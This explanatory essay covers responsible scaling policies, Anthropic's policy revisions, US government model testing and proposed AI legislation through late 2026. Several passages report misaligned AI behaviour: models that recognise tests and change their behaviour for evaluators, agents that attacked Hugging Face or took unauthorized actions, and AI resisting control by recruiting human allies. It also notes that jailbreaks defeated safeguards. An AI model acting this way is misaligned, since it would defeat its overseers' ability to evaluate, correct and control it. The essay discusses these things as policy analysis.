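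The third level did change the company's behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model carried little risk of helping people build weapons. Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, later credited the policy with pushing many departments to build strong defences against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He believed the company would not have achieved this without something very like the RSP. He is married to Anthropic's president, so his judgement deserves some caution, but it fits the theory that a stated threshold makes protective measures urgent.

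The next thresholds were much harder to meet. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of its policy, in which it no longer promised to stop on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. Williams and Freund describe this version in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as the policy's most significant update yet.

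Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. The old policy implied that Anthropic would soon need security against the best-equipped states, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing, potentially for years. He also described a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that risks are low but cannot convince anyone that they are high. More than nine months after applying ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the weapons risk was high. He thought a company that stopped in this zone would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm. He denied that RSPs were ever mainly meant to produce a voluntary pause, and cited METR's 2023 exception.

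Many people had understood the promise differently. One critic recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another complaint was that if a company can change a commitment whenever it likes, it has not committed itself to anything. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its promise.

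Karnofsky is right that METR allowed for competition from the start. But METR's exception was for a developer that had no alternatives left and was willing to say its own work was unsafe. Anthropic removed its promise before reaching that point. In the new policy, the company says it does not want to stop while less careful developers set the pace, and adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

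Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads the field. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its own models are safe. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when a binding rule would matter most.

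The thresholds are also still hard to apply. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI plausibly accounts for a doubling in the pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and the pace seems likely to keep rising. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. This resembles the second test, but METR looked only at well-specified tasks and compared Anthropic with its pace a year earlier, when AI was already helping. Careful people could therefore disagree about whether these figures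 show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

### Has anyone stopped?

Companies slowed down in 2026, but their published thresholds do not seem to have been the reason. After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Both pauses were partial, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that "neither is stopping." Anthropic had previously argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. RSPs were supposed to make slowdowns predictable, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

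The clearest case came on November 30, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. The delay could last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse.

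This is very close to what Christiano had hoped for. A company compared its protective measures with what its next model would need, found them inadequate, and waited. Amodei presented the delay as proactive and said no incident had caused it. Still, version 3.4 would have required Anthropic to wait only in the two situations described above, and in others the company could choose whether to pause.

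The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News, but shares move for many reasons. Six weeks is also a short time, though Amodei called it substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A pause of several years, which Karnofsky thought the old policy might have required, would be a far costlier test of how investors react.

### From promises to law

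Two sets of rules now make parts of the RSP idea mandatory. One is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and what they do when a model reaches one, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. But developers choose the thresholds themselves, and the law does not require them to promise to stop. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in documents separate from its RSP.

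The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, setting a condition for stopping that is indirectly backed by law. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But the companies write the criteria for what is acceptable, and Meta refused to sign.

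Supporters of the new Anthropic policy were not impressed by this progress. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that governments had not come close to requiring ambitious protective measures or pauses under set conditions. Hubinger said the original case for RSPs had depended on turning them into regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. A commenter asked why the European code did not count. It should count for something, but it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, which falls far short of the regulation Christiano wanted.

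Christiano's prediction that RSPs would help regulation therefore looks partly right. The laws came after the policies and closely resemble them, and requiring companies to publish a framework is easier when most of the large ones already have one. California's history fits this account. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a year later he signed SB 53, which mostly required companies to disclose and follow their own rules.

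The same history fits the critics' account, in which company policies gave politicians an easy way to avoid anything tougher. European lawmakers were already negotiating the AI Act before METR published its description, and the success of ChatGPT had created pressure for rules everywhere. Nobody can observe what the laws would have been if companies hadn't adopted RSPs, so we can't tell from the sequence of events whether the policies helped, made little difference or hindered regulation.

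Anthropic no longer promises to stop at danger signs on its own, but it now asks for a law that would require developers to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" but calls for legislation to slow it down. One option he supports is to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would apply the central rule of the 2023 policies to every developer. But Amodei made the proposal after a summer of break-ins and amid protests against his company, either of which could have led him to it even without RSPs.

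## Government testing and the ability to slow down

A law that makes developers stop at dangerous capabilities only works if somebody outside the companies can find those capabilities. In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a new body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and run tests of frontier models for "capabilities of national security concern". He would also advise on how to carry out such tests and reduce the risks. Elizabeth Kelly directed the institute, though Patel later introduced Christiano as its former head.

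VentureBeat reported in March 2024, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can and often worry about human extinction, would damage the agency's objectivity. A standards agency does need people with very different opinions to trust its measurements. But the job description didn't mention extinction or loss of control, and officials who had never heard of alignment would have wanted the same tests.

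### What the institute did

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. They assessed each model's knowledge of biology, its hacking ability and its skill at developing software and AI.

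One exercise tested something close to Christiano's main worry. The US institute asked Claude to improve some machine-learning models and scored the results from 0% for no improvement to 100% for the most that humans had achieved. Claude averaged 57%, against 48% for the best earlier model in the comparison. The institute also found that publicly known jailbreaks defeated Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic was not obliged to withhold the model, and released it.

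The institute also drafted voluntary guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models, which it published in July 2024 and revised in January 2025. It recommended that developers predict how people might misuse a model, measure the risk, protect the model from theft and confirm the risk is under control before release. The guidance closely resembles a responsible scaling policy, except that it deals with people misusing AI and contains little about AI acting on its own.

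### What tests can't do

The institute could not block a release, because NIST is not a regulator and the companies had signed their agreements voluntarily. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but they did not need permission to go ahead. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

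Tests just before release also come late for the danger that most concerns Christiano. A company can use a model to write code and do research for months before selling it. If AI systems take over AI research inside a company, the dangerous period may be over before the company has anything to release. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Even a regulator with full legal powers would have trouble testing models, because they can behave differently during tests. In one of his Toronto lectures in November 2026, Christiano said AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can't, or that it will behave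 well when nobody is checking. In 2022 Christiano had expected weaker systems to reveal their abilities because training rewards impressive performance. That may still be true, but it gives little reassurance about their intentions.

### The change to CAISI

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The testing and the voluntary agreements with companies continued. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It is hard to count an AI takeover among these, since nobody can demonstrate one in advance. He also told CAISI to examine foreign AI systems and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

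Christiano stayed on through the change and says on his website that he was technical lead at both the institute and CAISI, so he must have given up that role after June 2025. He then went back to running the Alignment Research Center. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation said he was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI but would recuse himself from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He could therefore no longer do the work the government had hired him for.

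CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that the administration first picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, but then appointed Chris Fall in April 2026. Fall resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head in July, the month of the attack on Hugging Face.

### What Washington did in 2026

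In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing system. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

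The government can evidently take a model off the market quickly under existing laws, which is more than many people would have expected in 2024. But export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreign adversaries, so they are a poor fit for a model that might escape its developer's control. Withdrawing a product also does not stop the developer from training a better one. Thirty days of early access could help officials find out whether a model poses this risk, if they look for it. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders could not check whether officials were looking.

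Several members of Congress wanted to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a more drastic bill in September. None of the four had become law by early December.

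| Proposal | Main feature | Would it address loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A regulator that can block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet | Only if the regulator counts it among the dangers |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Partly, but approval may come after months of internal use |
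| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Yes, but most measures would take 18 months to start |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development | Yes, directly |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Christiano wanted from a government, because it would place evaluators where the dangerous work happens and could slow that work down. But the law would take 18 months to start, which may be too late if superintelligence could arrive within a year, as Christiano thinks possible. In November Casar called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which targets the process that worries Christiano most.

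### The case for slowing down now

Christiano gave three Hinton Lectures in November 2026, part of an annual series hosted in Toronto by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He argued for an immediate slowdown in the lectures and on Patel's podcast the following week. He said AI could go from having moderate effects to being superhuman in a few months, and he did not expect progress to slow down by itself. Scott (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, quotes him as seeing "really no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years.

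He had recently watched something similar happen in mathematics, where he thought AI had made more progress in October than people had in the previous decade. He called this an "extremely alarming warning shot". Machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts more investment, and the leading companies are trying hard to automate it.

If clear danger signs appear only a few months before superhuman AI, developers will have to stop quickly. Christiano doubts that they could do so safely, mainly because of theft. If an American company stops after seeing its newest model trying to escape control, anyone who has stolen the model or its training methods can carry on. American officials then have to choose between continuing development they consider unsafe and letting an adversary take the lead. Christiano called this "one of the most likely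 ways" for things to go extremely badly.

Stealing AI companies' work does not seem to require much skill. According to Constantin, Christiano told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. They reached the workplace chat service Slack or OpenAI's shared code, and had enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. Christiano thought fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve.

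Christiano did not want to wait for clearer signs of danger because they might come too late for companies to build good security. Suppose good security takes nine months to build and the signs come three months before superhuman AI. A company that starts work on security when it sees the signs will finish six months too late. It could start now and keep developing AI at full speed, but it would have to hope that superhuman AI is more than nine months away, and anything it invents in the meantime could be stolen. Slowing down would give it more time to build security. Christiano told his audience in Toronto that "our brakes are not good enough" and that developers should slow down until they have better ones.

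Christiano also warned that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government tried to shut it down at that late stage, an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether the trouble came from the AI, the company or officials abusing their power. This is speculative, but it gives governments a reason to act earlier, while everyone can still see what they are doing.

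In 2023 Christiano thought developers could justify continuing if they had a good enough plan to detect rising risk and respond to it. By November 2026 he thought companies probably could not notice serious trouble or respond properly, and could not stop without being robbed. By his own test, they no longer had a good defence for continuing at full speed. His standard has changed less than his view of the facts. Mowshowitz says that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same situation in 2016.

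### What exactly should stop?

Christiano described the slowdown in two slightly different ways. On the podcast he asked developers to stop improving their training algorithms, both for pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and for reinforcement learning. Algorithms spread more easily than data centres because they are ideas, which can spread even without theft. In Toronto he went further and spoke of "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models". A company that followed the advice on the podcast could still train a much larger model with its existing methods.

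The narrower version leaves developers more to do, but it may not provide enough time. Companies would keep adding chips and could catch up quickly afterwards, as Christiano warned in 2023 about a pause in the West alone. Catching up matters less if developers use the time to improve security, because they would then be better able to stop again.

Six to twelve months also seems short. When Karnofsky explained why Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop, he said that security against the best-equipped states might have required a pause of several years. Keeping out unsophisticated intruders is much easier, but if the worry is China, the harder standard applies.

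Christiano admitted that few people shared his view. He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but he did not say what anyone at either company thought. He was also relying on some help from governments. In Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he calls an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the real risk is lower because governments will slow development sharply, but he thinks it would remain exceptionally high even then.

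### Why he joined OpenAI's board

Two months before the lectures, Christiano had joined the board that oversees OpenAI, one of the companies he was warning about. In his statement, he said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that he believed the company could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He said developers could slow down when necessary, publish evidence about risks and agree on common safety standards without waiting for a law. He also said that many researchers and leaders in the industry shared his fear that AI could improve itself too fast to be safe, and mentioned a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

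If OpenAI is helping to create a serious risk of takeover, a well-known critic on its board may make the company look more careful than it is. Christiano asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. That standard is sensible, but much of a board member's work is confidential, so the public may never know whether he prevented anything.

Christiano is a full member of the Foundation's board but only a non-voting observer on the board of the business it controls. His Safety and Security Committee has the final say over the release of new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. The Foundation describes the committee's role more broadly, as governing safety and security practices across the whole company, which could include how OpenAI protects its research. Christiano wanted to stop employees from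 improving algorithms, and a veto over releases would not do that by itself. He told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen, so his call for a slowdown does not show what the board thinks.

His choice makes more sense if OpenAI is going to build very powerful AI with or without him. A critic outside the company can speak freely, but he can't inspect an unreleased model or vote to delay it. The objection gets stronger the longer OpenAI carries on as before with Christiano on its board.

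### Pacing, treaties and China

Dario Amodei also wants slower progress but rejects a complete halt. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that if one company stopped, others would soon build the same thing, and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would keep going. He wanted to deny those states advanced chips, which would give democratic countries a lead they could use to be more careful. By the autumn he wanted legislation to slow development.

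Amodei and Christiano seem to agree that safety and security should keep pace with capabilities, but disagree about whether developers already fall short. Christiano thinks current security is too weak to justify any further work on algorithms. Amodei's six-week delay, announced two weeks after the podcast, was much shorter than the six to twelve months Christiano thought security might take.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that slowing down will require an international agreement. The group's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* contains a version of the trap Christiano describes. Chinese spies steal a model from the leading American company. The company later finds evidence that its newest AI is working against it, but its Chinese rival is only about two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, the company carries on because it fears losing the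 race, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. The scenario is fictional, but it illustrates how such a small lead could keep even a well-intentioned company from slowing down.

Christiano agrees that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take international coordination. He wants developers to start reducing it without waiting for an agreement because negotiations could take too long. Better security might make an agreement easier to keep, since a government that stops AI development has less to fear if nobody can steal its companies' work.

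The main objection to acting alone is still the worry about China. The best Chinese models were only some months behind the best American ones in late 2026, so a pause of six to twelve months could erase the American lead. Christiano answers that a lead in algorithms is worth little if China can steal them. This is a good answer if China can take most new methods soon after American researchers invent them, because a pause in that work would then give away very little. But if companies can keep most of their secrets, a pause would let Chinese researchers catch up through their own work. The break-ins by unskilled intruders suggest that a capable state could get in too, but they don't show that China has done so.
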